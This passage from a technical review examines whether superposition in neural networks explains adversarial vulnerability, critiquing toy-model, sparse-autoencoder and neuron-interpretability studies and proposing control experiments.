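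The last column matters more for the question of cause. Overlap fell by a factor of five, but accuracy under attack hardly changed. The attack overturned 80% of the network's correct answers at m = 2 and 85% at m = 10. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images, however, fell as the bottleneck narrowed, so Stevinson and colleagues argue that reduced capacity alone doesn't explain the narrow networks' vulnerability. But the figures also suggest that overlap in the last layer doesn't make these networks vulnerable.

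A supporter could reply that superposition in earlier layers stayed the same, or that ε was so large that most attacks succeeded anyway, which would hide any difference. Measuring the smallest successful perturbation for each image would settle the second point.

A similar pattern appeared without an inserted bottleneck. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Again, this shows that overlap influences the form of an attack, but not that it makes the attack possible.

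### Which features adversarial training drops

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to explain why adversarial training lowers superposition in the toy model with 100 features. The proposed explanation is that adversarial training makes the network abandon non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they need to overlap less. This would connect the superposition account with that of Ilyas and colleagues.

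The first experiment used identical features and compared ordinary with adversarial training at four values of S: 0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90. The adversarially trained network dropped more features at each value. But Elimadi chose this range because the effect appears there consistently. At 0.7 and below, both kinds of training dropped most features, and at 0.98 and above, both kept them all. The result therefore illustrates an effect within a selected range, and the agreement between the four values is not evidence that the effect is general.

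In the second experiment, Elimadi labelled the features in advance and multiplied the 30 "robust" ones by 6.0 and the 70 "non-robust" ones by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity, while the ordinary network dropped none at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90.

These amplitudes nearly guarantee the result. Ignoring an active weak feature adds a squared error of at most 0.2² = 0.04, versus up to 36 for a strong one. The perturbation size ε was a tenth of the average input length, which depends mostly on the strong features. At S = 0.9, about three strong features are active at a time, so the average length is about 9.4 and ε is about 0.9. An attacker can therefore change a weak feature by more than four times its largest possible value, which would make the feature useless however much it overlaps with others.

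Unlike Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features, the toy features also don't predict a class, because the model only copies its inputs. Elimadi acknowledges that the setup is an approximation. A fairer test would vary the ratio between the two amplitudes from 1 to 30 and report the ratio at which the network starts dropping features. It would also train a network on random noise of the same size. If that network dropped the same 70 features, the cause would be a poor signal-to-noise ratio rather than anything specific to attacks.

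Elimadi also reports that dropped features overlap more harmfully with the others, but the published method has three problems:

- The formula for the table of overlaps is WWᵀ. With 20 hidden units and 100 features, this is a 20 × 20 table whose rows are hidden units. Overlaps between features are in WᵀW, which is 100 × 100. The text describes comparing columns, so the code may be right and the formula wrong, but a replication should check.
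- The analysis normalises W first. If this means scaling each column to length 1, it magnifies the dropped features, whose columns were shorter than 0.01, and measures overlaps that have almost no effect in the network.
- Elimadi adds up each feature's overlaps and takes a total near −1 as a sign of antipodal pairs. But the five evenly spaced features in the earlier example also have a total of −1 each (2 × 0.31 − 2 × 0.81), and none of them has an opposite. Any set of unit-length directions that sum to zero gives the same total.

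### Sparse autoencoders on robust networks

For evidence from real networks, Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18 classifiers trained on ImageNet, some normally and some adversarially, with an L₂ ε of 1, 3 or 5. They couldn't set superposition in these networks or measure it directly, so they estimated it with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Here the dictionary had eight times as many directions as the layer had dimensions, and each reconstruction could use 8, 16 or 32 of them.

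The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that those networks have less superposition, because fewer overlapping features should be easier to separate. They say they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the reconstruction error.

Activations in robust networks may vary in fewer directions. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations, which equalises their scale but doesn't remove correlations between them. Correlated activations are easier to reconstruct from a few pieces. A simple check would be to reconstruct the same activations from an equal number of principal components, which involve no dictionary of features. Adversarially trained networks also differ from ordinary ones in many other ways, such as their confidence and clean accuracy.

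The missing control is an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on trained and randomly initialised language models of many sizes. In many settings, the autoencoders had similar reconstruction quality on both kinds of model, and similar scores for how easily an automated system could explain the directions they found. A random network has learned no features, so good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found learned features. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several other methods also give plausible explanations of random networks.

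The dictionary may also matter less than expected. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixed some of the autoencoder's parts at random values, and a few of these versions matched the reconstruction quality of fully trained ones.

Gorton and Lewis compared trained networks with each other, so these results don't refute their work, but the difference in error does need a baseline. A researcher could train the same autoencoders on an untrained ResNet18 and on one that has memorised random labels. If autoencoder error measures the superposition that makes networks vulnerable, the error should be high wherever vulnerability is high. A researcher could also repeat the original comparison with partly random autoencoders. If robust networks still had lower errors, the difference would probably come from the general statistics of their activations rather than from learned features.

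Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary directions were active for clean and attacked images. Under PGD, the average rose from 126 to 351 in the last stage of the network and from 73 to 101 in the stage before it. They expected such increases if attacks work by disturbing many features at once.

FGSM raised the count in the last stage only from 126 to 128, although it raised the count in the earliest layer more than PGD did. If FGSM fooled the network on many of these images, an attack can work without a large rise in the last stage. PGD also keeps perturbing the image after the network's answer has changed, so some of the extra activity may come after the network has failed. A fair comparison would use only successful attacks, each at its smallest successful size, and include random noise of the same size.

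Autoencoders trained on clean images can represent an attack. Stevinson and colleagues passed activations from a CLIP image network through ready-made autoencoders at four layers. The network still misclassified most of the images on which the attack had succeeded, with accuracy recovering to only 1% or 2% at three of the layers and 11% at the last.

Gorton and Lewis state the main limit themselves. Without a way to change superposition in real networks, they can't say how much it contributes to vulnerability, or rule out other causes. (Their description of the ResNet18 stages also gives widths of 256 to 2,048, which are those of the larger ResNet-50, so anyone repeating the work should check which network they used.)

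### Weights, width and depth

The features-per-dimension measure doesn't carry over to real networks either. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the weights of one layer quadruples the measure but doesn't change the network's predicted class. The toy model avoids this problem because it uses the same weights to compress and to reconstruct, so changing their scale would increase the reconstruction error.

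Another objection is that experiments have found deep, narrow networks to be less vulnerable than shallow, wide ones of the same size. If narrow layers force features to overlap, the superposition account predicts the opposite. One reply is that superposition depends on the ratio of stored features to neurons across the whole network, which may be the same for both shapes. Critics answer that a narrow layer still has to carry the same information about an image in fewer neurons. Neither side measured superposition in these networks, so the comparison is only weak evidence against the account. Supporters still need to specify whether their prediction is about single layers or whole networks.

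### Do clean neurons mean no superposition?

Late in 2026, several researchers questioned whether networks mix unrelated concepts as much as earlier researchers studying superposition had assumed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata also argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer had seemed too mixed to interpret. After changes to the architecture, but not to the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

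Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most neurons have a single dominant function, though some do have several. Owen Lewis co-wrote both this paper and the one that attributes adversarial examples to superposition.

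In one language model, switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss on predicting text by only 2.9%. The share that can be switched off varies between models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that, to stay within the same rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%, which was still about twenty times as many neurons.

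These findings weaken the case for superposition among neurons, but they don't show that it is absent elsewhere. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, where a neuron responds to several things. Polysemanticity can occur without superposition, for instance when a layer stores features at right angles to each other but not aligned with its neurons.

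Conversely, a transformer could have something like superposition in its residual stream but not among its neurons. The residual stream is a shared list of numbers that neurons add their outputs to and later layers read. A layer usually has several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, their output directions couldn't all be at right angles. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) holds roughly this view.

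The last layer of an image classifier has the same problem. As Stevinson and colleagues note, ResNet-18 computes logits for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers, so some class directions must overlap even if each neuron represents only one feature.

Most of the neuron studies also cover language models on normal inputs, whereas an attacker searches for unusual ones. A neuron that mixes concepts in 1% of ordinary cases could still mix them often under attack. To test this directly, a researcher could attack the original and redesigned InceptionV1 networks and compare the smallest successful perturbations on images that both classify correctly. If the redesigned network were just as easy to fool, mixed concepts within neurons would be an unlikely cause of its vulnerability. If it were more robust, the architectural changes would still need testing, since they might have improved robustness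 for some other reason.
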